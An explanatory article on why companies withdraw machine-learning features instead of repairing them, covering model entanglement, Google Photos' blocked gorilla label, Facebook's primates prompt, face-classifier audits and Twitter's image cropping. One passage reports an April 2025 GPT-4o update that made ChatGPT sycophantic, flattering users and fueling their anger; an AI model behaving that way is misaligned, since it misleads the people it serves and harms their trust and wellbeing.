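# Switching off algorithmic features instead of repairing them

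## What it means to switch off a learned feature

Companies that build products on machine learning sometimes respond to a fault by removing the affected feature instead of correcting the model behind it. Well-known examples involve the labels in Google Photos, Twitter's automatic image cropping, Amazon's experimental résumé screener, Facebook's Trending list and Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from web searches.

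In a more recent example, Google announced on July 30, 2026, that users of Google Earth, its satellite-imagery service, could generate pictures of real places with an image model called Nano Banana 2. Researchers and open-source intelligence experts, who verify events from public material such as satellite photographs, complained that the tool could produce convincing fakes, as The Straits Times reported in *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). Google switched the tool off the next day. In a statement quoted by Schenck (2026) in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, the company mentioned screenshots that "appear to violate our policies". It planned to restore the tool once it had stricter guardrails. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, discusses the episode alongside a Meta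 photo tool that lasted a week.

Google Earth kept running throughout. The image generator is therefore a feature, meaning a part of a product that users or staff can see and use, and that the owner can remove while the rest keeps working.

### Why a model has no line to fix

A learned system is software whose behavior comes from a model fitted to data rather than from rules someone wrote, a difference that matters most when something goes wrong.

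Suppose an online shop charges postage twice on orders to Alaska because one instruction in its code adds the charge and a second adds it again. A programmer can find and delete the second instruction, run the tests and be fairly confident that orders to Ohio still cost the same. Old and badly organized code makes this harder, but the fault still has a location. Good engineers try to keep faults easy to locate. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, credit strict boundaries between components with making isolated changes easy.

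A model that labels photographs has no line of code that recognizes a wolf. It turns pixels into a label using parameters, often many millions of numbers. Nobody chooses these numbers individually; they are set by training, which uses many examples to adjust them in small steps, in whichever direction reduces the error. A parameter that contributes to mistaking a husky for a wolf will therefore usually also contribute to telling a husky from a sofa, so an engineer who changes it affects both. Better engineers could not simply have avoided this, because teams turn to learning, as Sculley and colleagues point out, when they cannot express the behavior they want in software logic without relying on data.

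The same paper calls the resulting condition entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a model with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, if the typical values of $x_1$ shift, or an engineer adds or removes an input, the weights on all the other inputs may change. They may also change when engineers alter the learning settings or the selection of training data.

A toy model illustrates the mechanism. It predicts an apartment's price, in thousands of dollars, from its floor area in square meters and its number of rooms. In the training data, apartments of every size average 25 square meters per room.

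1. Trained on both inputs: price = 2 × area + 10 × rooms.
2. Trained again without area: price = 60 × rooms.
3. An apartment with 5 rooms and 90 square meters: 230 before, 300 after.

The weight on rooms rose from 10 to 60 without anyone editing it, because the number of rooms now has to supply the information that area used to supply (10 + 2 × 25 = 60). The number of rooms has become a proxy, an input that stands in for a trait the model never received. An apartment of ordinary proportions, with 5 rooms and 125 square meters, comes out at 300 under both versions, but the estimate for the cramped apartment has risen by $70,000. An engineer who checked only ordinary apartments would not notice the change.

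The paper's claim that "No inputs are ever really independent" is a little too strong. If the number of rooms had carried no information about area, its weight would have stayed at 10. When a task divides naturally into sub-problems, engineers can also train a separate model for each, which limits how far a change spreads. Researchers have since developed ways to edit or steer a trained model directly, with varying precision.

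As a shortcut, a team can leave the model alone and train a second, smaller one to correct its mistakes. The second model then depends on the particular errors of the first, so a later improvement to the first can make the pair worse. Sculley and colleagues warn that a stack of such corrections can end in deadlock, where improving any single part harms the whole.

Entanglement persists in much larger systems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and fueling their anger. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which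 had been holding sycophancy in check.

### From repair to withdrawal

The owner of a misbehaving learned system has roughly five responses, which the table arranges from the most precise to the coarsest.

| Response | What the owner does | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Changes the system so that it does its task without the fault | The whole feature |
| Output filter | Adds a rule after the model that blocks certain outputs | The feature minus those outputs, on an unchanged model |
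| Rollback | Replaces the model with an earlier version of itself | The whole feature, without the newer version's gains |
| Pause | Switches the feature off and states an intention to restore it | The rest of the product |
| Withdrawal | Ends the feature because of its behavior or poor results, with no announced plan to bring it back | The rest of the product |

Owners often use several of these measures in turn, and rarely in the table's order. OpenAI finished releasing its update on a Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing written instructions the model receives before each conversation. Like an output filter, this leaves the model's parameters alone, but it acts before the model runs rather than after. On Monday the company began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. Repair came last. OpenAI's first post on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed refinements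 to the company's core training techniques among the steps still to come. Coarse measures are quick because the owner can use them without understanding the fault.

A rollback requires an earlier version worth returning to, which ChatGPT had. Google Earth's image generator was a day old and had no such version, so Google paused the feature, although its statement used the words "rolling back". Companies' own terms for these actions are unreliable, so it is more useful to look at what they switched off and what they promised.

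An owner can also use an output filter for a partial withdrawal, removing some of a feature's outputs, such as one label, and leaving the rest on. If the owner never corrects the model, the partial withdrawal stays in place.

Even repair is less precise than it sounds. After outside investigators found flaws in a model that several hundred US hospitals used to predict sepsis, its maker, the health-software company Epic, released a second version with completely different inputs and a different target to predict. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a repair, and in the usual sense of the word it is. But because Epic built a new model for the same job, the repair does not demonstrate fine-grained control, which is the ability to change one behavior of a system as intended while leaving the others as they were.

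Switching off a learned feature, unlike repairing it, hardly touches the model. Sculley and colleagues estimate that machine learning may account for at most 5% of the code in a mature system. The rest is ordinary software that carries data in and results out. An off switch can sit in that software, so an owner can have full control of the switch while having very little control over the model.

Switching off a feature also does not undo what it has already done. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, lists what can outlast a system: work routines built around its scores, records that contain its outputs as if they were facts, staff who have lost practice in judging for themselves, and responsibility that nobody has accepted. Engineers can clean up a badly built system while it runs, but these residues remain after it is gone. In the best-documented case, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning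 model from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that about 26,000 families had been wrongly accused. In 2021, with the system gone, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. Frimpong offers plausible mechanisms more than evidence for the subtler residues, such as habits of judgment that staff pick up from a model.

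### Control kept, control lost, or neither

Withdrawing a system may show that the people in charge still control it, since they decided to stop it and it stopped. It may also show that they had already lost fine-grained control and could do nothing except stop it. These readings can both be true, as a driver whose steering has failed may still have brakes, but they raise different worries about more capable systems, and the arguments for each need evidence from actual cases.

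Both readings assume the owner wanted a repair. A third possibility is that a repair was available, but the owner judged that it would cost too much or serve the wrong goal.

Meta's photo tool is a good example of switching off a learned feature. In July 2026 the company released Muse Image, an image generator that could use photos from any public Instagram account as reference material unless the account's owner opted out. Users objected on privacy grounds, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings. Meta ended the Instagram feature within a week. Veiga (2026), in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*, quotes the company's verdict that it had "missed the mark". The feature worked as Meta had designed it, and a more accurate model would not have addressed any of the complaints, so the withdrawal is not evidence about whether Meta could correct its model.

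Johnson and colleagues found the same pattern more widely when they studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with at least one owner giving the algorithm up. Critics often objected to a system's existence rather than its errors, since a face-recognition system that makes fewer mistakes is also a more effective surveillance tool. The collection includes algorithms that people wrote by hand as well as learned ones, which limits its use as evidence about learned systems in particular. But owners give up software even when there is a line of code they could change, so giving it up does not by itself show that the fault was beyond repair.

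*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) gives rough figures on why owners abandon AI systems. A search of a public repository of 2,109 incidents and controversies found 91 systems, under 5% of the total, whose owners had stopped building or using them, and 77 of these had already been in use. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 cases and poor model performance in only 23. Because the repository collects harms that reached the public, outcry is probably overrepresented and cost underrepresented. Ethical concerns were much less common in a small survey of practitioners. Of 17 projects that respondents had abandoned, or thought their employer should have, 14 had run into development difficulties, 9 lacked resources and 3 raised ethical concerns. Neither set of figures isolates the cases where engineers tried and failed to correct a model, which are the most relevant to the second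 reading.

### Four questions for each case

Switching off a feature looks much the same under all three interpretations, so they have to be told apart by the circumstances around it. Four of these circumstances are worth establishing in every case.

1. Who found the fault? People cannot correct a behavior that they have not noticed. OpenAI's automated evaluations and its trial with a small group of users both looked good before the April 2025 update. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and the company released it anyway. A firm that learns of a fault from strangers may be perfectly able to repair it, but its testing has failed at an earlier point.

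2. Was a fix known? An owner who tried to correct the model and failed is in a different position from one who never tried. Johnson and colleagues report that many owners attempted a repair before giving up. They also report that relatively few explained their decision in public, so the answer often has to come from elsewhere, for instance from what other engineers could do with similar models at the time.

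3. What replaced the feature? If an older method does the job about as well, the owner had little reason to pay for a repair. When British exam boards threw out the grades that an algorithm had assigned, they used teachers' assessments. Replacement is harder where other work depends on the system: after US courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care benefits, officials scrambled to put a new process in place. A chatbot that stands alone can simply go.

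4. Did it come back? A feature that returns with the fault gone is good evidence that a repair existed. Returns are common enough that Chappidi and Singh had to exclude some apparent abandonments because the owner had updated or reintroduced the system. Others stopped in one place and later carried on in another, as Uber's self-driving cars did in Pittsburgh after the company suspended them in Tempe. A system can also survive under another name. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that forecasts where crimes will happen, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica.

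## Google Photos and the blocked gorilla label

The best-known partial withdrawal concerns one label in Google Photos, an app Google released in May 2015 to store people's pictures and sort them into folders by what they show, such as dogs or a birthday party. On June 28, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old programmer in Brooklyn, found that the app had created a folder called "Gorillas" containing photos of him and a friend, who are both Black. Comparing Black people to apes is a centuries-old racist insult, so this was far worse than an ordinary labeling mistake.

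A learned system sorted the photos. Rosenberg (2013), in *Improving Photo Search*, had explained how Google's software tags pictures by their content, using thousands of concepts from flowers to jet skis. Most of Alciné's folders were labeled correctly. CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* lists airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and a graduation. The gorilla folder held about 80 photos, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (2021), and Alciné noticed that the error affected only pictures of him with this one friend.

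### From a failed fix to a block

Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social products, answered Alciné's complaint on Twitter in about two hours and asked to examine the data in his account. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* (2015) reprints their exchange about the attempted repair. At one point a search for "gorilla" still brought up two of the photos. Zunger then reported that the app should no longer make folders with that label and that searches were "mostly fixed", except for photos in which the software had not detected a face.

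Google seems to have first tried withholding the gorilla tag from any photo that contained a human face, which would have kept the label for actual gorillas. But this rule depended on a face detector, itself a learned system, which missed faces in the photos where the rule was needed. USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015) reported that when this first fix failed, Google stopped giving the tag to any photo.

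Zunger also promised longer-term fixes. The two examples he gave, quoted in PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, were a list of words to be careful about in photos of people and "better recognition of dark-skinned faces". Google apologized and said it was looking at how to prevent similar mistakes. It promised to improve the system but not to bring the label back, so the removal counts as a partial withdrawal rather than a pause.

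*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) cites two former Google employees, who said the company had trained the model on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few employees to test the feature before launch. Alciné had suspected the training data from the start and asked on Twitter what sample images Google had collected. However, a shortage of data may not fully explain errors of this kind. A month before the Google error, the photo-sharing site Flickr had introduced automatic tags, which labeled both a Black man and a white woman as apes, according to USA Today.

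### What later tests found

More than two years passed before anyone checked the promised fixes in detail. For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters uploaded 40,000 images that included many animals. Searches for pandas and poodles worked well. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, although "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked. They then uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas from two animal charities. They could find some of these by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo", but not by naming the animal. A Google spokesperson confirmed the company was blocking the four words.

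The New York Times ran a smaller test in May 2023, using 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects, but it compared four companies' photo apps.

| App | Searches for other animals | Searches for gorillas and other apes or monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Mostly accurate | No results |
| Apple Photos | Accurate | No results, except photos containing the written word, such as a roll of Gorilla Tape |
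| Amazon Photos | Results mixed with other animals | A mixture of primates |
| Microsoft OneDrive | No results | No results |

The searches for other animals help distinguish a block from poor recognition. OneDrive found no animals of any kind, so its failure to find gorillas is no sign of a block. Google's and Apple's apps could find cats, kangaroos and even lemurs, which are primates but more distant relatives of humans than monkeys and apes are. Their failure to find monkeys and apes is therefore hard to explain as poor recognition. Apple declined to comment, so the evidence that it had imposed its own block is this pattern and a 2019 complaint from an iPhone user who could not find monkeys in their photos.

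By 2023, Google's block had also expanded to baboons and orangutans, which WIRED could still find in 2018. A collection of 44 images would be weak evidence for this by itself, but a Google spokesman, Michael Marconi, confirmed that the company was preventing the app from labeling anything as a monkey or ape. Google removed more labels and restored none, even though image recognition improved enormously during this period.

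There appears to be no published test of comparable quality from 2025 or 2026. Google Photos now has both a classic keyword search and Ask Photos, which uses Google's Gemini models to answer questions in ordinary language. Digital Trends' *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* describes how users can switch between them at the top of the results page. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos has trouble finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A block could explain this, but the cause may be poor search, since the same users complain about Ask Photos' results in general. The Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* states that the block was still in place nearly a decade later, but does not describe a test.

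A stronger clue is that Google still seems to block individual words in the app. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* reported a user's finding that searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" failed in both kinds of search, while "hemp" brought up the expected pictures. Whether "gorilla" is still blocked is unconfirmed, and the last solid evidence dates from May 2023.

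### A filter on one product

The gorilla block is an output filter. In outline, the model scores many possible labels for a photo, the app keeps the labels with high scores, and the filter deletes any on a list of forbidden words. A search for a forbidden word returns nothing.

WIRED's results support this account. Its reporters could find capuchin and colobus monkeys if they left the word "monkey" out of the search, so the block applied to the word rather than the animals. Some other Google products could name gorillas at the time. In WIRED's test, Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service that Google sells to other businesses, labeled a photo of an adult gorilla with twin babies "western gorilla" with 94% confidence. Google Assistant, a voice assistant, suggested "mountain gorilla" for the same photo. Google Lens, an object-identification tool recently added to the Photos app, returned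 the message that it was "not seeing this clearly yet".

Google could therefore recognize gorillas in 2018 but was suppressing that ability in its consumer photo products. Whether the model inside Google Photos had the ability is less certain, since Cloud Vision and Assistant may have run on different models. Lens provides further evidence, because in the 2023 test it would not name a gorilla but did offer other photos of gorillas as visual matches. A repair would also require that the model never apply the label to a person, and a successful test on gorilla photos does not show whether it meets that requirement.

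The filter also blocks the insulting label without correcting the confusion behind it. In April 2025 the photographer William Damien described, in PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos*, how an iPhone search for "dog" returned a portrait of his late grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana. He could not mark the result as wrong. Apple's apparent block on apes and monkeys could not have prevented this error. Removing a label is workable only when few people will miss it, and Apple can hardly block "dog", one of the most useful words in a photo search.

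Google could not have solved a similar problem in its Nest security camera by blocking a label. The camera was meant to tell users whether a person on their property was someone they knew, and during internal testing it mistook some Black people for animals. A person familiar with the episode told The New York Times that Google hurried to fix the fault before the camera reached customers. The source did not explain what the engineers changed, so the account is weak evidence about how well they could correct the model, but it does suggest that Google tried harder to repair a function the product needed.

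### Why such a rare error resists repair

According to Marconi, Google had diversified its training images and worked with outside experts by 2023. He said Google kept the block because the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". A calculation with invented figures shows how this could be true even for a very good model.

Suppose users' libraries contain a billion photos of people, and the model mistakes a person for a gorilla once in every 10 million of them.

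$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = 100 \text{ offensive labels}$$

Suppose the libraries also contain a million photos of gorillas, and the model correctly labels 90% of them. It then applies the gorilla label 900,100 times, and 900,000 of those (99.99%) are correct. The label is excellent by the usual measures, but 100 photos of people are still labeled in a way that insults them.

Average accuracy is not enough to decide whether to switch the label back on, because it counts calling a person a gorilla the same as calling a gorilla a chimpanzee. If the company cares far more about mislabeling people, it needs to know how often that happens and how bad it is. With these figures, blocking the label is worthwhile if one offensive label does more harm than 9,000 correct ones do good. That condition is not hard to meet, since most users will never search for a gorilla.

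Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, made roughly this argument to The New York Times. She supported removing the label "at least for a while" and said that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion fault will come to light. According to Shah, Google Photos now has more than 1.5 billion monthly users and stores trillions of files. If a trillion of those files were photos of people, a model a thousand times more accurate than the one in the example would still produce 100 offensive labels.

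Proving that a model is good enough is also difficult. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent test photos is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10 million, a company would have to run the model on about 30 million photos of people without a mistake. A bound of one in a billion would require about 3 billion photos. Testers would need to inspect only the photos that the model labeled as gorillas, but the collection would have to be as varied as users' pictures, including those with bad lighting and odd angles.

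Real errors are also correlated. Alciné's album contained about 80, all involving the same friend. A fault can be extremely rare across all users and still affect one person repeatedly. A test collection will miss it if it contains nobody who looks like that person in similar light.

Vicente Ordóñez, a computer-vision researcher at Rice University, thought that by 2023 Google and Apple might be able to tell people from other primates and be holding back because another mistake would hurt their reputations. But he also asked how anyone could trust the software for other purposes if the companies left such problems unsolved. Alciné told the newspaper that he would never have faith in this kind of AI. Blocking the label was probably the right decision for the product, but people outside Google cannot see whether the model improved, because the output that would reveal the fault no longer appears.

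### Facebook switches off a whole feature

After a similar error in 2021, Facebook removed much more than a label. Some users who watched a Daily Mail video of Black men in confrontations with white civilians and police officers saw an automated prompt asking whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about "Primates". According to The New York Times' *Facebook Apologizes After A.I. Puts 'Primates' Label on Video of Black Men* (2021), Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, received a screenshot of the prompt from a friend and posted it on a feedback forum for current and former staff. Facebook called the prompt "an unacceptable error", apologized and began an investigation.

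Facebook also disabled its entire topic recommendation feature. The video had been online for more than a year by then, according to NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021), though it is unclear how many people had seen the prompt or for how long. A word filter like Google's would have stopped this message. Facebook may have judged that it could not list in advance every topic that might be insulting next to some video. It also lost little by turning the prompts off, since people could still watch videos without them.

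Facebook's error came six years after Alciné's complaint had made headlines around the world. The company also had one of the largest collections of user-uploaded images to train its models on, so a lack of pictures is a less convincing explanation than it was for Google, although Facebook may not have used a representative selection. As with Google Photos, an outsider found the fault. Facebook promised to look for the cause, but press reports at the time mention no commitment to restore the prompts, so switching them off was closer to a withdrawal than a pause.

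### Face classifiers that companies did repair

Companies can sometimes correct a model that works badly on dark-skinned people, and can do it within months. The clearest evidence concerns commercial software that guesses from a photo whether a face is male or female. *Gender Shades*, an MIT Media Lab audit, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, in May 2017. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%. On lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's error rate was 0.0% and IBM's was 0.3%.

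The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same benchmark, a set of politicians' portraits roughly balanced between men and women and between lighter and darker skin. All three companies had released new versions by then.

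| Product | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap between worst and best group, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

The groups in the table combine sex and skin type. Every product still had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women, but that rate also fell the most, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error fell too, so the companies did not achieve this by making results worse for everyone else. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women. This makes it plausible that publicity pushed the three named companies to act, but does not prove it, because nobody had measured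 Amazon or Kairos earlier.

The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because a company could have tuned its product to the benchmark's portraits. The researchers had not given the benchmark to any company, but their paper contained enough information to rebuild it. Error rates also depend heavily on how errors are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, where the re-audit found 17.0%, but IBM had counted only the cases in which its software was more than 99% confident.

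The companies emphasized better training data in their statements but disclosed few details. Former Google employees had attributed the Google Photos problem to a shortage of images of Black people, which a determined company could address by 2018. Collecting the missing images can also cause harm. When Google set out in 2019 to add dark-skinned faces to the data for a phone's face-recognition feature, its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students.

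An improvement that counted as a repair for these classifiers would not have been enough for the gorilla label. An error rate of 1.5% is very good for software that guesses a person's sex, but it is 150,000 times the rate in the invented example above. The tasks are different, so the figures do not carry over directly, but they show that whether a feature counts as repaired depends heavily on how many mistakes its owner will accept.

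Microsoft had successfully repaired its gender classification feature, but in June 2022 it stopped offering the feature to new customers, along with tools that claimed to detect a person's age or emotional state. The company explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that customers might use such predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

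## Twitter's automatic image cropping

In 2021 Twitter, now called X, largely stopped cropping photos in users' posts automatically, on the grounds that people should decide for themselves how their pictures look. Microsoft took a similar view a year later when it retired an accurate gender classifier because of how customers might use it. Twitter's case is unusually well documented because the company published both its code and its measurements of the software's fault.

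### How the cropper worked

People upload photos of different shapes and sizes to Twitter. The company cropped them to a consistent size in the timeline, the scrolling list of posts, so that users could see more posts at a glance. At first the software centered the crop on the most prominent face, or on the middle of the picture if it found no face. In January 2018 Twitter announced a replacement, saying that the face detector often missed faces and sometimes found them where there were none.

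The new system relied on saliency, which is how likely people are to look at each part of an image. Researchers measure it with eye trackers, which record where people's eyes rest. Faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast tend to attract the most attention. A neural network can learn from eye-tracking recordings to predict where people would look in a new photo. Twitter trained a small network to imitate larger, slower ones so that it could crop every image in real time.

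Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, describe the procedure. All three worked for the company.

1. The software lays a grid of points over the image, and the network gives each point a saliency score.
2. The software picks the point with the highest score, a kind of selection known in mathematics as argmax.
3. If the scores on the left and right halves of the image are nearly the same, the software ignores that point and crops around the center.
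4. Otherwise it trims either the width or the height to get the required shape, keeping the chosen point inside the crop.

Only the scores come from a learned model. The other steps are ordinary rules, which engineers can rewrite without retraining anything.

### Complaints and an early promise

In September 2020, users began posting tall, narrow images with a face at the top and another at the bottom, so that a crop could show only one of them. The best-known example paired Barack Obama with Mitch McConnell, the white senator who then led the Republican majority, and Twitter's crop showed McConnell. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane later tested the same image on two similar products in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. Google's would have shown Obama, while Apple's model gave its highest score to McConnell's red tie. Other Twitter users had found crops that centered on a woman's chest or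 legs.

A few striking examples cannot show whether a system generally favors one group. To test this, Vinay Prabhu ran 92 trials in 2020 using portraits with a white background. The crop favored Black faces over white ones in these trials, the opposite of what the viral images suggested.

Twitter had looked for bias too, before launch. As Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains, its engineers combined two faces in one image, recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias, but 200 trials are too few to rule out a moderate one. Even if a cropper favors neither group, chance will often move the result several percentage points away from 50%. The usual 95% margin is

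$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.07$$

so anything between 43% and 57% would have looked like chance. In the company's later study, the crop favored white people over Black people in 54% of pairings. If that was also the true rate in the earlier test, 200 trials had only about a one-in-five chance of revealing it.

In the same statement, dated October 1, 2020, Twitter admitted that it should have published these tests at launch. It also promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to follow the principle of "what you see is what you get", so that a photo would look the same in the timeline as in the draft post. Twitter committed to cutting back automatic cropping before it had measured the fault properly, since Yee and colleagues did not collect their photographs until November. In March 2021, Twitter began testing a display that showed standard-shaped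 photos in full on phones. In May, it released this display to everyone, along with an accurate preview, and published the study.

### Whom the crop favored

Yee and colleagues built a data set called WikiCeleb from pictures of celebrities, with gender and ethnicity labels from the public database Wikidata. They compared photos of Black women (621), Black men (1,348), white women (213) and white men (606). For each of the six possible pairs of groups, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which person the highest-scoring point fell on. They repeated this 10,000 times per pair.

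Their standard was demographic parity, under which a system selects members of different groups at equal rates. A cropper falls short of it for group $a$, compared with group $b$, if

$$\frac{P(R=1 \mid A=a)}{P(R=1 \mid A=b)} \le 1-\epsilon$$

where $R=1$ means that the highest-scoring point falls on the person in question, $A$ is that person's group, and $\epsilon$ is the shortfall one is willing to tolerate. Equal rates give a ratio of 1. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives most of the results as deviations from 50%, from which the shares and ratios below follow.

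| Comparison | Favored group | Share of pairings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | White men | 52% | 0.92 |
| White people and Black people | White people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White women and Black women | White women | 57% | 0.75 |
| Women and men | Women | 58% | 0.72 |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% | 0.57 |

The study gives a margin of error of about one percentage point for its six group comparisons, so even the smallest gap in the table is unlikely to be due to chance. But the margin covers only the random pairing of these particular photos. Each of the 213 pictures of white women appeared about 47 times per comparison of 10,000 pairings, and a different set of celebrities might have produced noticeably different figures.

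In a variant of the experiment, Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately and compared the highest scores, instead of joining the photos first. Women still had an advantage over men. Among men, however, the advantage shifted from white faces to Black faces, and among women the advantage for white faces shrank. The model and the photos were the same, so the racial disparity cannot have come from the faces alone.

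Contrast is one possible explanation, because most WikiCeleb photos have dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, and Prabhu's early trials on white backgrounds had favored Black faces. Yee and colleagues call this speculative, and the later audit makes it harder to accept as the full explanation. For each pair of groups, Prabhu and colleagues made 500 tall images of standardized portraits separated by a white strip, as in the Obama–McConnell picture. If contrast with the surroundings were decisive, the strip should have helped the darker faces, but Twitter's crop kept the white woman over the Black woman in 409 of 500 images (82%) and over the Black man in 448 (90%).

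The same audit found that a small change in lighting, proportions or background could change which group the cropper favored. A company could therefore adjust its cropper until it favored each group at equal rates on one collection of photos and still get unequal rates on another. This makes the bias very hard to control precisely, and is also a reason not to treat any single percentage as the size of Twitter's bias.

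### Crops that missed the head

Yee and colleagues also checked the complaint that the crops focused on women's bodies. They selected 100 photos of women and 100 of men, all tall enough that they probably showed the whole body and all with more than one highly salient area. The algorithm cropped at most 3 photos in each group away from the head. In those cases it gave the highest score to something like a jersey number or a badge, and the pattern was the same for both sexes.

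Prabhu and colleagues found a far higher rate by testing the kind of picture that had prompted the complaints. They collected 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, where the backdrop is covered in logos. Twitter's software cropped 138 of them (41%) to the body, and the rate ranged from 19% to 79% across albums. The software often gave its highest score to a logo behind the woman or to something she was wearing. The two results are compatible because text and other eye-catching details seem to be the cause in both, but Twitter's sample contained too few photos like these to show how common the fault could be.

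This fault looks repairable. When the auditors combined Apple's saliency model with Twitter's own cropping rule, all 336 crops stayed on the face. Google's cropper cut off part of a face in only three photos. A different model would have solved the problem for these pictures, but it could still have had other faults. In tests with pairs of faces, Apple's model favored Black women over white women in 396 of 500 images, a disparity almost as large as the one in favor of white women in Twitter's model. The auditors warn against concluding that either rival is better overall.

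### Argmax bias

Part of the disparity came from the rule of cropping around the highest-scoring point, regardless of why the scores differed. This rule turns a tiny difference in scores into an all-or-nothing difference in who appears, an effect Yee and colleagues call argmax bias.

In a hypothetical set of 100 photos, each photo shows one person from group A and one from group B. A's face scores 0.51 and B's scores 0.49 in 60 of the photos, and the scores are reversed in the other 40. The example ignores everything in the photos except the two faces.

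| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| Crops under argmax | 60 | 40 |
| Expected crops if chance decides in proportion to the scores | 50.2 | 49.8 |

The network gives the two groups almost equal scores, but A gets 50% more crops than B. If engineers chose crops at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores, they would nearly eliminate the gap without changing the network's parameters.

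Repetition makes the problem worse. If 10,000 users post a photo in which two people score 0.51 and 0.49, argmax, which selects the highest score, shows the first person every time. Viewers can't see that the scores were close, and may assume that the person in the crop is the one who matters. Yee and colleagues observed that scores for different people in a group photo usually differ only slightly, so such cases should be common, but they left measuring the size of the effect for later work.

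### Fixes that Twitter knew about

The study compares argmax cropping with five alternatives.

| Alternative | How it works | User's control | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Picks a point by chance, in proportion to the scores | None | Identical photos can get different crops, some around unimportant areas |
| Averaging | Centers the crop on the average position of the salient points | None | The crop can land between two people |
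| Choice among top points | Offers the user several high-scoring points | Some | More work, and none of the points may suit |
| Focal point selection | Lets the user mark any point | Full | More work, even for people who do not care |
| No crop | Shows the whole image, with padding if necessary | The image appears as uploaded | Very long or wide images become tiny |

Sampling and averaging would reduce argmax bias with a modest change to the rules and no effort from users, but both can produce poor crops. In the Obama–McConnell picture, averaging could center the crop on the white space between the two men. Google's cropper similarly showed neither face in 17% to 22% of the auditors' tall images, although the auditors suspect the cause was a rule about symmetry rather than averaging.

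Combining automatic cropping with user choice seems more promising. Yee and colleagues suggest that the software could crop automatically when one point clearly stands out, and ask the user to confirm when the top points are far apart. Most people would rarely see the question, and a person would decide how to crop the most contentious photos.

These options were theoretical, and the study did not test them on users. It also reports no attempt to retrain the network and did not examine whether the eye-tracking recordings had caused the disparity. Twitter had several partial fixes available and chose not to pursue them.

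### The case for leaving the choice to people

Yee and colleagues recommended removing automatic cropping even though they had listed ways to reduce the disparity. Their main concern was representational harm, which occurs when a picture or description reinforces a group's lower standing, for example by stereotyping its members or leaving them out. The gorilla label in Google Photos is a clear example. Researchers distinguish representational harm from allocative harm, in which a system denies someone a resource such as a job or a loan.

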